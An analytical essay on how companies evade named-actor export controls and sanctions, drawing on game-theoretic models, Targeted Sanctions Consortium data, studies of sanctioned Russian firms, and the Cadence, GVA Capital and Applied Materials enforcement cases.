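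It is much harder to stop a company that needs something only once. If it wants one machine tool and its front takes delivery in the fourth month, listing the front in the fifth is too late. The company's gain depends on whether the front survives until delivery, not on how many months it lasts. A new front has also done the least to attract attention during that period. A licence requirement or an allowlist has an advantage here because the government can examine the buyer before the goods leave.

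Many goods fall between the two. The machine tool may need spare parts for years. An AI server keeps running after BIS lists its owner, but an owner trying to keep up with its competitors will want newer ones. A file that its holder can copy, such as the weights of a trained AI model, is the extreme case of a single purchase.

Buyers can also stockpile, meeting a continuing need with a single purchase. If the factory's front company buys two years' worth of engines in its first order, a listing one year later has no effect for another year. Large first orders from new companies therefore deserve suspicion.

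### Governments with reasons not to enforce

A government decides how much effort to put into detecting sanctions violations. In *When Are Sanctions Effective?* (2014), Bapat and Kwon use a game-theoretic model to examine when a government will enforce sanctions against its own firms. They argue that it often has reasons not to, because the sanctions also burden those firms.

Suppose American companies supply a third of the parts that a listed manufacturer needs, and a Japanese competitor could replace them within a year. Under strict enforcement, the American companies would lose a customer permanently, while the manufacturer would have one difficult year. A government that expects this might announce the listing, take the credit and check few of the shipments. If the American companies supplied nearly everything and had no competitors, enforcement would hurt the manufacturer far more, but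 the American companies would also lose more sales.

Broad sanctions do cost the sender's own firms a lot, as the theory assumes. Bryan Early, in *Busted Sanctions* (2015), cites an estimate that US sanctions cost American businesses $12 billion to $18 billion a year in lost exports during the 1990s. A control on a named company should usually cost firms less, because they can still sell to everyone else in the country. The theory therefore predicts that governments will enforce named-actor controls more willingly than embargoes, except where the listed company is a major customer.

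American practice partly fits the theory. Kessler says that before 2025 penalties were "anemic" and many businesses saw export controls as a cost of doing business. He was praising his own administration at the expense of the last one, but BIS's penalties did rise from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The costs to exporters are unlikely to change that quickly. The model may therefore explain why enforcement is often weak, but explaining why it suddenly becomes stricter also requires looking at politics.

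By Peters's account, BIS's enforcement arm received $87 million in fiscal 2025 and brought in well over twice that in penalties and forfeitures, so a shortage of public money is not a convincing excuse for weak enforcement.

### Third countries that profit

The front and its suppliers are often in a third country, whose government has its own interests. Early distinguishes two ways in which such a country can undermine sanctions. In the more common one, its traders make money by dealing with the target, and their government protects them or looks away. In the other, a government gives the target aid for political reasons, as the Soviet Union did for Cuba. Aid is expensive, so few governments provide it. (A target's own government can also make up the losses of listed firms, which is the subject of Ahn and Ludema's model of shielding.)

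His example of the trading kind involves gold. In 2012, when Iran had lost much of its access to international banking, it sold natural gas to Turkey for lira and used the lira to buy gold. After direct shipments to Iran attracted bad publicity, couriers began flying the gold to Dubai, often in their hand luggage. Turkish gold exports to the United Arab Emirates rose from $7 million in July to $1.9 billion in August. The couriers complied with Emirati law, which let each traveller bring in up to 50 kilograms.

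Early tested his theory on 96 cases of US sanctions between 1950 and 2002. He found that sanctions were much less likely to succeed if the target had even one major trading partner of this kind, and that America's allies were more likely than other countries to become one. He argues that an alliance gives a government political cover to protect its traders, because Washington is reluctant to punish an ally.

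These sanctions targeted states, and Early counts them as successful if the target gave in to a political demand. A named-actor control can be worthwhile even if all it does is deny a company some parts. Dubai could replace the banks that Iran had lost because gold is interchangeable. It could resell an American chip but not make one, so the manufacturer still has a chance to stop the sale. Early's finding about profit applies better to named-actor controls. A country that earns fees, rent and jobs from trading companies has little reason to find out which of them are fronts, so a front can operate for more months before it is listed.

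In earlier work, Drezner attributed the failures of sanctions by groups of countries to poor enforcement, as private traders cheat and governments backslide, rather than to difficulty in reaching an agreement.

More recent models include leaks from the start. *The geometry of inconvenience and perverse equilibria in trade networks* (2025) models the sanctioning country and its target as trading heavily with third countries but hardly at all with each other. In this model, the effect of sanctions depends on the shape of the trade network, and the third countries have a strong incentive to keep trading with both sides.

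*Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) adds that some goods are easier to redirect than others. Russia shipped about 91% less crude to the countries behind the EU embargo and the G7 price cap in the year after those measures began, but its total exports by sea hardly changed because other buyers took the oil. About 90% of Iran's crude exports reach China through transfers between ships and false labelling as Malaysian oil, and China's recorded imports from Malaysia have exceeded what Malaysia produces. Specialised inputs, such as neon and palladium, are harder to replace at short notice, so the model assigns them a higher cost of disruption. These examples concern the trade of whole countries, and the oil figures cover a target's sales rather than its purchases, but the distinction should still hold for a listed company. It can buy a standard bearing from almost anybody, but to get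 a specialised part it has to find a front that can deal with one of a few manufacturers.

### Threatening the middlemen

Secondary sanctions are penalties that a government threatens to impose on foreigners for dealing with its targets, even if the deal has no connection to its territory. They work by lowering the profit a third party can expect from such a deal. Imagine a bank in Dubai that earns $2 million a year from a listed client and $200 million from business that depends on access to American banks. If losing that access would cost it a year of the larger income, it should drop the client once keeping it brings more than a 1% chance of losing access. A threat that large can work even if Washington is not especially good at detecting such deals.

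New US measures against companies trading precious metals with Iran curbed Turkey's part in the gold-trading scheme, but Early expected Iran to find another route. He also points out that pressing a third country antagonises its government, often an allied one, and that others may be ready to take over its trade.

Governments can instead target the professionals who set up fronts. *Complex Systems of Secrecy* (2023), a study of oligarchs' offshore networks, tested how well those networks survive the removal of different members. It concludes that sanctions should target the intermediaries who serve a country's elite, instead of or as well as the elite themselves. There is good reason to expect this to work, because a lawyer who sets up companies for thirty clients risks losing them all if he is sanctioned, and each client would then face higher set-up costs. But the study overstates the evidence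 when it says the approach has a "solid track record". It relies on the claim that a ban on intermediaries contributed to Iran's decision to accept the 2015 nuclear agreement, and Iran was under many other pressures at the time.

The threat of large penalties also leads banks and exporters to over-comply, refusing business that the rules allow. A bank that earns $5,000 a year from a small importer will close the account rather than spend $10,000 finding out who owns the company, even if the importer is almost certainly innocent. This is rational for the bank, because it would pay the whole penalty for a mistake but keeps none of the benefit when an honest company goes on trading.

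Over-compliance has a mixed effect on evasion. A front company is of little use without a bank account, so cautious banks raise the cost of setting one up and may stop fronts unknown to officials. They also turn away honest new customers, who look much the same on paper. Some of those turned away, honest or not, will move to smaller banks and trading houses with no American business. Washington has little leverage over these firms, which makes them useful to a listed buyer.

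## What statistical studies find about named targets

Researchers have measured the effects of targeted sanctions mainly by comparing many sanctions campaigns or by tracking the accounts and share prices of the companies involved. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium (2019), a group of more than 50 scholars and officials, produced the first comprehensive database of the UN's targeted sanctions, covering 1991 onward. Thomas Biersteker of the Graduate Institute in Geneva and Sue Eckert of Brown University directed the work.

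### How the Consortium scored UN sanctions

Biersteker, Tourinho and Eckert (2016), in *The effectiveness of United Nations targeted sanctions*, observe that most officials and journalists judge sanctions country by country. That makes it hard to say whether the sanctions on Somalia, for instance, have worked, because the Security Council has changed both their purpose and their targets since they began in 1992.

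The Consortium therefore split each country's sanctions into episodes. A new episode usually starts with a new Security Council resolution that changes the type of sanction, the target, the purpose or the level of enforcement. The Consortium left out periods of comprehensive embargo.

One Libyan episode, for example, runs from April 1999 to September 2003. Libya had handed over two suspects in the bombing of Pan Am flight 103, and the Council had suspended its sanctions without ending them. Libya then paid compensation and renounced terrorism. The researchers scored the episode 4 out of 5 for coercion because Libya did what the Council wanted, but not on its exact terms.

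They scored episodes separately for coercing the target, constraining it and signalling that it had broken a norm. For each aim, they gave the outcome a score from 1 to 5. They also scored how much UN sanctions had contributed to that outcome, from 0 (the sanctions made matters worse) to 5 (they were the most important factor). The two scores together produce a verdict:

| Outcome | Contribution 0–2 | Contribution 3–5 |
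|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Ineffective | Ineffective |
| 3 | Ineffective | Mixed |
| 4–5 | Ineffective | Effective |

A target can therefore meet every demand and still count as a failure for sanctions, if the researchers think something else made it give in. But the standard for contribution is fairly low, since a score of 3 only requires sanctions to have reinforced other measures.

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium's scale for constraint matters most for named-actor controls. An episode scores 2 if the target can manage the extra costs, perhaps because evasion is easy. It scores 3 if costs rise slightly, and the Consortium accepts trade diverted through third countries as evidence of that. It scores 4 if, for example, the target makes a minor change in strategy or shows signs that it may be short of money or supplies.

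Diverted trade is a reasonable sign of modest success if the aim is to raise the target's costs, since the target has to pay the middlemen. It is a less reasonable one if the aim is to keep the target from getting the goods, especially when the target needs to buy something only once.

### Success rates in two editions

The researchers published early results in 2012, in the Targeted Sanctions Consortium's *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* (2012). That edition left out four countries' sanctions, including those on Iraq and Rwanda, partly for lack of money and because fieldwork was difficult. The fuller results, which Biersteker (2015), in *UN sanctions and peace negotiations*, reports, cover 63 episodes in 23 sanctions regimes. The share of attempts that counted as effective fell for every aim:

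| Aim | 2012 edition (56 episodes) | 2015 figures (63 episodes) |
|---|---|---|
| Coerce | 13% | 10% |
| Constrain | 42% | 27% |
| Signal | 43% | 27% |
| All aims together | 31% | 22% |

The larger sample can't fully explain the fall in success rates, because the number of successes also fell. Successful attempts to constrain went down from 22 to 16, and successful signals from 24 to 17. The researchers must have rescored some of the original episodes or redrawn their boundaries.

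They had warned that the 2012 results were preliminary and that such databases contain "thousands of semi-subjective judgments". The change roughly shows how much those judgements matter. Coercion still succeeded least often after the revision, so that finding deserves more confidence than any of the percentages.

The percentages are also based on few cases. The 10% for coercion represents five successes in about 50 attempts, so reclassifying one episode would change it by two percentage points. Biersteker gives 27% for signalling in one table and 25.4% in another, a difference of about one episode. He also cautions that the overall figure of 22% makes sanctions look more effective than they are, because it gives signalling the same weight as coercion, which is much harder to achieve.

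The coercion rate may be too low, because the database covers only sanctions that the Council imposed and misses targets that gave in to a threat. *How and when do sanctions work?*, by Biersteker and van Bergeijk, gives the example of President Saleh of Yemen, for whom the threat of sanctions was reportedly an important factor in his decision to step down in 2012.

These success rates include sanctions that don't name any person or company. The Consortium counts an arms embargo on a whole country as a targeted sanction because it restricts only one kind of trade. Arms embargoes were present in 87% of the episodes, and sanctions on individuals or organisations in 73%. More than a quarter of the episodes therefore had no sanctions on named actors, and most of the rest combined such sanctions with other restrictions.

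The 2012 edition contains some hints about what listings add. Arms embargoes were among the least effective measures when the Council imposed them alone. Attempts at coercion succeeded more often when the Council named its targets at once and included the regime's main supporters. Bans on commodities, particularly diamonds, were also associated with success. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium stresses that these are correlations, and they are weak because that edition has only six successful cases of coercion.

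Results also varied with the type of target. Biersteker reports that sanctions were effective at constraining targets in two-thirds of the episodes against terrorism. According to UN monitoring reports, sanctions almost completely stopped al-Qaeda from moving money across borders through regulated financial institutions after 2001. In the seven episodes against nuclear proliferation, in Iran and North Korea, sanctions were not effective at any of the three aims.

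Those seven episodes are probably the closest match in the database to modern export controls, because the targets were trying to buy specialised technology. The result is discouraging, but *Targeted Sanctions*, from the Graduate Institute, Geneva, gives 1 January 2014 as the cut-off for the effectiveness scores, more than a year before Iran accepted the 2015 nuclear agreement. A new assessment might rate some of the Iranian episodes higher for coercion.

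### Separating sanctions from force and diplomacy

The UN never used sanctions alone. In the 2015 figures, diplomacy accompanied them in 97% of episodes, peacekeepers in 59% and military force in 55%. Regional organisations imposed their own sanctions in 77% of episodes, and individual countries did so in 63%. Because no group of targets faced only sanctions, the researchers had to judge how much the sanctions contributed.

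Liberia in 2003 shows how difficult this can be. In May the Security Council added a ban on Liberian timber to its existing sanctions. In June President Charles Taylor's government signed a ceasefire, and in August he went into exile. But rebels had already come within ten kilometres of the capital in March, and a war crimes court had indicted Taylor in June.

Biersteker believes the timber ban contributed to the ceasefire but that the fighting and the indictment probably mattered more. On the contribution scale, a 2 means that other measures appear most important, while a 3 means that sanctions reinforced other measures. Both descriptions arguably fit the ceasefire, but the sanctions could count as effective only if they scored a 3.

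The statistics can also mislead readers who ignore the underlying cases. Diplomacy was under way in all of the ineffective episodes but only 87.5% of the effective ones. The only episodes without negotiations were two against al-Qaeda, and these scored well on constraint, so the difference doesn't mean that diplomacy makes sanctions less effective.

### Evasion as a yes-or-no question

For each episode, the researchers recorded whether the target used any of 15 methods of evading or coping with sanctions, including front companies, forged documents, relatives' bank accounts, disguised ships, stockpiling and trade through third countries. Some methods can be lawful, such as finding new investors or making a product domestically. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium calls these coping rather than evasion, a distinction close to the one between avoidance and evasion.

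Each answer is yes or no, so a target with one front company gets the same code as a target with fifty. The database doesn't record how much the fronts bought or how long they lasted, so it lacks figures needed to calculate the profits from evasion, such as how many months the average front stays useful.

Evasion was common even where sanctions succeeded. In the 2012 edition, the Targeted Sanctions Consortium links effective constraint of targets to their use of disguised identities, informal money transfers, safe havens and trade through third countries. This may be because targets have no reason to evade sanctions that don't hurt them.

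It could also reflect how closely each target was investigated. According to the same edition, effective episodes were more likely to have a panel of experts. These panels gather evidence on how the sanctions are working, whereas a target that nobody investigates may appear not to evade at all. The Consortium's data are good evidence that evasion takes many forms, but they can't establish how much it weakens sanctions.

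### Shielding strategic firms

Company accounts measure the cost of sanctions more directly. *The Sword and the Shield* (Ahn and Ludema, 2017) studies companies that the United States and the European Union sanctioned after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. It first models why some of those companies might appear unharmed.

In the model, sanctions stop a firm from buying some of its inputs abroad. The firm has to make do with the remaining inputs, which raises the cost of each unit it produces:

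unit cost = n^(1/(1 − ξ))

Here n is the share of inputs the firm can still buy, and ξ (xi), which is greater than 1, measures how easily it can substitute one input for another. Without sanctions, n and the unit cost are both 1.

Suppose a firm gets 80% of its inputs at home and sanctions cut off the rest. Its unit cost rises by 25% if substitution is difficult (ξ = 2), but by only about 6% if substitution is easy (ξ = 5).

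The firm passes the cost on to its private customers, who then buy less. Its revenue from them is proportional to:

unit cost^(1 − σ)

where σ (sigma) measures how sensitive customers are to price. With σ = 3, revenue falls by 36% in the difficult case and by 11% in the easy one. Operating profit, before fixed costs, falls by the same percentages. These parameter values are only illustrations, but they show why two firms that lose the same share of their inputs can suffer very differently.

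The target's government also buys from these firms and can threaten to nationalise them. Nationalisation has a cost, so the threat is believable only if the government badly needs what the firm makes. Other firms can refuse a poor offer from the government and rely on their private sales. They keep the profit from those sales in good times and bear the losses under sanctions.

A strategic firm has no such choice. The government offers it terms that leave no profit, and in exchange covers its losses when costs rise. If sanctions cut the operating profit on private sales by $36 million, the owners of an ordinary firm lose $36 million. If the firm is strategic, the government shields it by taking that loss, and the firm's accounts hardly change.

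The argument does not depend on the threat of nationalisation. A government might protect a strategic firm with cheap loans or generous contracts because it needs tanks, or because the owner is a friend of the president, and the firm's accounts would look much the same.

### What sanctioned Russian firms lost

To test the model, Ahn and Ludema matched the sanctions lists to nearly 600 firms and more than 2,000 subsidiaries. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in sanctioned firms' results with the change in similar unsanctioned firms' results over the same period.

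The comparison with other firms is necessary because the price of oil, Russia's main export, collapsed at about the same time. For example, a sanctioned steelmaker's revenue might fall from $100 million to $60 million while revenue at each of its unsanctioned Russian peers falls from $100 million to $80 million. The sanctioned firm has lost 40% of its revenue, but its peers lost 20% without being sanctioned. Relative to them, its revenue is down 25%, from $80 million to $60 million.

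On average, sanctioned firms lost about a quarter of their revenue, more than half of their asset value and about a third of their employees compared with their peers. These large effects suggest that naming companies raised their costs substantially. *The sword and the shield* (Ahn and Ludema 2019), the revised version of the paper, finds greater losses in sectors that depend on Western services. This fits the model, in which harm depends on what a firm needs and how easily it can find a substitute.

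Firms that Russia had classed as strategic before the sanctions largely escaped these losses. The government therefore can't have chosen them in response to their losses under sanctions. They may still differ from other firms in ways that protected them, for instance by selling more to the army and less to private customers. The result supports the shielding model but doesn't rule out simpler explanations.

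The method also assumes that sanctioned firms would otherwise have done about as well as others in their industry. But the US and EU picked companies with links to the Russian leadership, and those companies might have performed differently from their competitors anyway. Ahn worked at the US State Department when he wrote the paper, though the paper states that its conclusions are the researchers' own.

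Subsidiaries in which a sanctioned company held only a minority stake were not formally under sanctions, but they lost about as much as majority-owned ones. This suggests that limiting the sanctioned owner's stake to 49% does not make a company safe. Banks may have refused to deal with such companies out of caution, or the companies may have depended on orders and loans from the sanctioned owner.

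But an average can obscure companies that escaped the effects of sanctions. The Czech refiner SAFINA got its normal banking terms back after Viktor Vekselberg's stake passed to a former executive of his group. A company is also better off if its sanctioned owner appears to have left than if its register still shows him with 49%.

A University of Florida study of 180 listed firms and their subsidiaries found that the losses faded. Both findings can be right, because Ahn and Ludema estimated an average for the period after listing, and their paper appeared less than four years after the first Crimea sanctions. An average over a short period can be large even if firms later recover.

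Recovery would also fit the broader evidence on sanctions. Using data mainly on sanctions against countries, Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that about 40% of successes in changing behaviour came in the first year, while at least 60% of failures lasted more than three years. They attribute this to targets adjusting their economies. Part of the pattern would appear even without adjustment, because governments usually lift sanctions that have worked and keep those that haven't. Adjustment is still a plausible explanation for a company that has had time to find new suppliers.

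A company can recover by finding lawful replacements, getting help from its government or buying through fronts. Its revenue would look the same in all three cases, so the government that imposed the export controls can't tell from revenue alone whether the company is evading them.

Neither kind of result shows whether the sanctions changed Russian state policy. Ahn and Ludema do not claim that they did, and note that Ukraine had not regained its territory by 2017.

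### What share prices reveal

Company accounts take months to appear, but share prices react to news at once. In an event study, researchers compare a company's share return around an announcement with the return they would have expected given the overall market's movement, and attribute the difference to the news.

Ahn and Ludema cite an event study by Stone (2016) that seems to disagree with their results. Stone examined the 11 largest Russian energy companies and banks and found that sanctions news lowered share prices in the targeted sectors, but that sanctioned companies did no worse than unsanctioned ones in the same sector. He attributed this to foreign investors and banks pulling out of the whole sector to be safe.

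If Stone is right, comparing sanctioned firms with others in their industry understates the damage, because the other firms were also harmed. But his sample was tiny and consisted of very large companies, some of which the state had strong reasons to protect. Ahn and Ludema covered far more firms, including privately held ones, so their estimate is the better guide to the typical target.

Share prices also moved when sanctions on Iran seemed likely to end. Draca and colleagues (2017), whose work Ahn and Ludema also describe, studied companies on the Tehran stock exchange during the nuclear talks. Shares in companies linked to sanctioned organisations gained significantly at the time of the diplomatic breakthrough. Investors evidently thought the sanctions had been costing those companies money, or at least that lifting them would make the companies more valuable.

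For export controls, researchers can look at the supplier's shares instead. An event study of additions to the Entity List found that American suppliers' returns fell by 2.2 percentage points. For a supplier worth $10 billion, that would be a loss of $220 million.

The fall in the supplier's share price measures a cost to the country imposing the control rather than to its target. It helps to explain why a government might be reluctant to enforce a listing against an important customer, as Bapat and Kwon's model predicts. It also provides some indirect evidence about evasion. Investors apparently expected at least some of the sales to disappear, since they would have had less reason to mark down the shares if they had expected the supplier to keep selling the same goods through distributors or subsidiaries.

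Investors can be wrong, though, and they may have had other worries, such as retaliation by China or further listings. A share price on the day of the announcement also can't show what the listed customer does over the following year, such as switching to a supplier in another country.

### Gains that the studies miss

Studies of listed firms share a serious weakness. If a listed company moves its business to an affiliate that the researchers don't know about, they record the company's loss but not the affiliate's gain.

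Suppose a listed company's revenue falls from $100 million to $75 million. Its unlisted affiliate, which a former executive owns on paper, takes over the lost business and grows from $20 million to $45 million. Together they still take in $120 million, but a study of the listed company alone would report a 25% fall in revenue.

The error is larger if the affiliate is one of the firms used for comparison. If there are ten comparison firms with revenue of $20 million each, and only the affiliate's revenue grows, the group's total might rise from $200 million to $225 million, or by 12.5%. The listed company's revenue would then have fallen by a third relative to the group's, although the business as a whole had lost nothing.

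An honest competitor that picks up the listed company's customers distorts the comparison in the same way, but the listed company really has lost the business, and only the size of the estimate is wrong.

Ahn and Ludema did include subsidiaries, and found that minority-owned ones also lost revenue, which is evidence that business was not moving to those companies on a large scale. It is weak evidence about companies held in someone else's name, which the register doesn't show as subsidiaries. The method is also hard to apply to a front company registered after the listing, because difference-in-differences needs results from before and after the event, and a new company has none from before.

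The large fall in assets is hard to interpret for the same reason. Sanctioned firms lost more than half their asset value but only a quarter of their revenue. Some of the fall in assets may have happened because factories and shares were worth less after Western buyers and lenders left. But a company that sells property to a friend of its owner also reports fewer assets. Vekselberg's companies reduced several holdings this way, and a study of their accounts would count the reductions as damage whether or not he kept control.

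The problem would be at least as great for a listed Chinese technology company. Its recorded imports of American chips could drop to zero while a distributor in another country placed the orders. Its patent filings could decline because a subsidiary had started to file instead. Its sales could fall because it had spun off a product line that a new owner still made. Researchers cannot tell from these figures whether a company has lost access to technology or moved its work elsewhere, unless they can trace the goods or the staff.

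A better test would track the goods. If a listing denied a company a type of chip, the total number reaching the company and everyone who might be buying for it should fall. Researchers could look for matching increases in orders by new companies, or in exports to third countries, soon after a listing. They would still have to guess which new buyers were connected to the listed company.

### Comparison with country-wide restrictions

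National trade figures avoid part of this problem, because moving an order from one Russian company to another doesn't change how much Russia imports. Crozet and Hinz (2016) used monthly trade data for many countries and records of individual French exporters, and found that trade between Russia and many EU economies fell sharply after 2014. Some of the restrictions were country-wide, including Russia's ban on food from the countries that had sanctioned it.

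That broader view makes it harder to isolate the effect of sanctions. Crozet and Hinz acknowledge that most of the fall came from cheaper oil, Russia's weak economy and political uncertainty. Other studies of the Russian economy had the same problem. The International Monetary Fund forecast in 2015 that sanctions could cut Russian output by 1% to 1.5%, and most researchers have concluded that oil prices did far more harm. Ahn and Ludema could compare sanctioned firms with others exposed to the same oil shock, but researchers studying the whole economy have no equivalent comparison group.

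National data can also miss trade that shifts from one route to another. Other buyers took the Russian oil that the EU embargo kept out of Europe, for example, but data on Russia's oil trade with Europe alone would have made the embargo look like a near-complete success. According to Ahn and Ludema, Haidar (2017) found in customs records that Iranian exporters likewise redirected their non-oil goods to other markets after sanctions in 2008.

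Sanctions on countries also succeed more often when the two sides trade heavily. Biersteker and van Bergeijk report a success rate of about a third overall, but nearly half when trade between the two sides exceeds 10% of the target's national output. One would expect a similar pattern for listed companies. A listing can do real damage to a company that buys most of its essential parts from the country that lists it, but even perfect enforcement will achieve little if the company buys few parts there. For companies, however, the relevant share includes purchases made through intermediaries, which are the least likely to appear in company accounts and customs records.

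## What enforcement cases show about evasion

Enforcement files often reveal who placed an order or where the goods went, which studies of accounts and share prices rarely do. This is because the government can demand a company's emails, and the company usually admits the facts when it settles. BIS and OFAC closed four well-documented cases between June 2025 and June 2026. A different part of the control failed in each: the customer's name, the record of who owned an investment, the route the goods took, and the supplier's own checks.

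### A listed university with a second name

In February 2015 BIS put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List. The university had used American components to build supercomputers that US officials linked to nuclear weapons work. Cadence Design Systems, a California company that makes chip-design tools, kept supplying the university for more than five years. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary booked the orders under the name Central South CAD Center.

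BIS did not add CSCC to the Entity List as an alias of the university until June 2022, so an exporter who searched the list for that name before then would have found nothing. Cadence had dropped CSCC as a customer almost two years earlier. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, the address in Cadence's customer database, 54 Beiya Road, does not exist, but there is a 54 Deya Road on the university's campus.

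Cadence's sales staff in China knew of the customer CSCC's connection to the listed university. On the day of the listing, the company's export control officer emailed colleagues that sales to the university would now require licences. Three months later, the head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. The subsidiary named the university in letters inviting CSCC staff to training abroad, and engineers installed the equipment on its campus. Some employees hid the connection from Cadence's compliance staff, and the sales team earned commission.

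Head office also had warnings. In 2016 a vice-president told a colleague that CSCC designed chips for the supercomputer programme. In April 2020 a credit manager reported that Cadence had been reviewing CSCC's credit since 2011 without ever seeing its accounts, and that there was "literally nothing" about it in English. A finance executive suggested relying on CSCC's payment history, and Cadence exported another $15.6 million. Cadence had asked in 2019 for a written assurance that no prohibited user was involved, but a front company would presumably sign a false one to keep buying.

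BIS counted 56 illegal transactions worth $45.3 million. About half of that was hardware that Cadence sold, and another $9.9 million was equipment it lent.

Cadence's American lawyers found the link in September 2020, when they tightened their checks in response to a change in BIS's separate rule on military end users. They stopped sales to CSCC. Cadence then agreed to assign CSCC's contracts to Phytium, an unlisted chip designer that shared staff with CSCC. One employee called the two "the same customer". Software and chip designs went to Phytium until February 2021, and BIS listed Phytium that April. The transfers broke the rules even before the listing, because nobody may pass on an item while knowing, or having reason to know, that it was exported illegally.

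An ownership rule would have made little difference here. CSCC was another name for the university, so the listing already applied to it. BIS links Phytium to the university through people and contracts and does not mention shares, so a 50 percent rule would have covered Phytium only if listed parties owned at least half of it. Requiring the buyer to prove its identity before the first delivery would have been more likely to work, because CSCC had no published accounts and a false address.

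In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty. It owed $140.6 million after the two agencies credited part of each other's penalties, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025). That is about three times the value of the goods. The company had not reported itself, and prosecutors gave it only partial credit for cooperating.

### A trust with no listed shareholder

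OFAC fined the San Francisco firm GVA Capital almost $216 million over an investment it managed for Suleiman Kerimov. That investment was one part of a much larger fortune. Kerimov's American assets were in Heritage Trust, a Delaware trust set up in July 2017, nine months before OFAC listed him. The trust held about $1.3 billion in June 2022.

OFAC (2025) describes one part of this structure, in which the trust owned a company in the British Virgin Islands that owned a partnership in Guernsey. In 2016 the partnership put $20 million into a Delaware company that GVA Capital had set up to hold shares in an American business. Kerimov's nephew, Nariman Gadzhiev, handled the details.

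Ownership rules are hard to apply to trusts because trustees hold the property for the benefit of others, and there may be no share register showing the listed person's percentage. GVA Capital's lawyer cleared the Guernsey partnership in 2018 because no listed person nominally owned half of it. But OFAC decided that Kerimov had kept an interest in the trust and, through it, in the partnership. The lawyer had also warned the firm that no sale could involve Kerimov, even indirectly.

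According to OFAC, the freeze applied from the day of the listing, 6 April 2018. But OFAC heard about the shares only in April 2021, when somebody was about to transfer them, and it was June 2022 before it told the trust that its property was blocked. For more than four years, the freeze depended on people who either did not know about it or did not want to know. OFAC says it acted just in time to stop the whole trust from leaving the United States.

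GVA Capital tried to sell the investment in 2019 and again in 2020, asking the trust's American representatives formally and the nephew informally. One of the representatives replied in 2019 that the sale could not go ahead "at this time", and the second attempt seems to have failed too. In 2021 the firm prepared to distribute the shares, but a dispute over who was owed what delayed this. OFAC does not say that a sanctions check stopped any of these efforts. Meanwhile the stake's value rose to as much as $436 million. A freeze does not prevent an asset from gaining value, so Kerimov's interest was worth far more at its peak than when OFAC listed him, though he could not lawfully use it.

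These are OFAC's findings. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the penalty is neither a settlement nor an admission, so the record is less certain than in the export cases. Still, some of the best evidence came from GVA Capital itself, which told the court in a 2023 lawsuit over the investment that Kerimov had "installed" his nephew to manage it. The firm handed over about 1,300 documents two years after certifying that its original 173 were complete, which cost it another $2 million.

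Vladimir Potanin's foundations for his children, which were in Liechtenstein rather than Delaware, raised the same difficulty. In both cases the register was accurate but incomplete, and OFAC had to establish who had supplied the money and who was giving the instructions.

That kind of investigation needs a capable government wherever the trust or company is based, and most governments do badly. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, reviews how well countries apply UN financial sanctions to listed parties. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, FATF's June 2025 report on sanctions evasion found that only 16% of assessed countries were highly effective at this. FATF also warned that complex corporate structures and digital assets were making enforcement harder.

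The 16% is a share of countries, not money, so it would understate the share of money covered if the big financial centres were among the better performers. It also concerns UN lists, which all member states must apply. The United States listed Kerimov on its own, and a government with no legal duty to freeze his property has less reason to look for it.

### Machines finished in South Korea

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, ordered machines under its own name from Applied Materials, a Californian maker of chipmaking equipment. Senior executives at the two companies discussed the deliveries openly with each other. The attempt to get round the export control lay in where Applied Materials finished the machines.

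The machines were ion implanters, which shoot charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Applied Materials built the machines' main modules in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped them directly to China. BIS controlled most of Applied Materials' equipment only lightly, so SMIC needed no licence for it, but a restriction on SMIC by name would change that.

Applied Materials began preparing before the restriction existed. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, its trade staff began discussing a "dual-build" process in spring 2020, in case BIS restricted customers with military connections. The company would start each order in Gloucester, send the half-built modules and remaining parts to South Korea, and finish the modules there.

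On 25 September 2020 BIS sent the company an is-informed letter, a notice to one exporter that it needs a licence for specified exports, in this case certain equipment for SMIC. The next day a manager wrote that the Korean plan had to go into "hyper drive". BIS added SMIC and several subsidiaries to the Entity List in December, and the first shipment from Korea followed in March 2021. By June 2022 SMIC had received equipment for 54 implanters, worth about $118 million. BIS's charges also covered two attempted shipments, which brought the total to $126 million.

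The company's trade staff believed that the work in Korea made the machines Korean. They relied on "substantial transformation", a test from customs law. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) explains that importers use this test to determine a product's country of origin. Staff turned it into a checklist that gave heavy weight to hours of labour. The company's computer system automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, and staff lifted the block whenever a machine passed the checklist.

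Export law contains no such test. BIS held that the equipment remained American because production began in Massachusetts and nearly all the parts came from there. Some modules were only stored in Korea.

Selling SMIC a machine that was actually made in Korea might have been legal. Under BIS's de minimis rule, a foreign-made product usually falls outside American control if controlled US content makes up no more than 25% of its value. Suppose a Korean manufacturer builds a $2 million machine with $400,000 of controlled American parts. The share is 20%, so the manufacturer can sell the machine to SMIC without a licence unless another rule applies. With $600,000 of such parts, the share is 30%, and the manufacturer needs a licence. The de minimis rule did not cover Applied Materials' machines because they were not foreign-made.

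Applied Materials also shipped items to SMIC that it understood to be outside the rules, and it supplied SMIC affiliates that BIS had not listed. BIS did not charge it for either. For nearly two years, the company made some shipments that, by BIS's account, broke the control and others that may have avoided it without breaking it, for the same customer and the same commercial reason.

Applied Materials had a well-documented commercial reason to keep supplying SMIC. Losing the implanter business would have cost it $112 million to $150 million a year in revenue, and losing SMIC altogether would have cost more than $1 billion a year. Competitors were telling SMIC that they could deliver at once. Applied Materials had applied for licences to ship directly, but went ahead with the Korean route while it waited for decisions.

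Applied Materials paid $252.5 million in February 2026. BIS's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) describes the penalty as twice the value of the goods, the legal maximum, and the second-highest in BIS's history. It equals roughly two years of the implanter revenue the company had feared losing. BIS also imposed a three-year export ban but suspended it on condition that the company pays and completes two audits. Applied Materials says the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their own investigations without action, according to TrendForce, citing Reuters.

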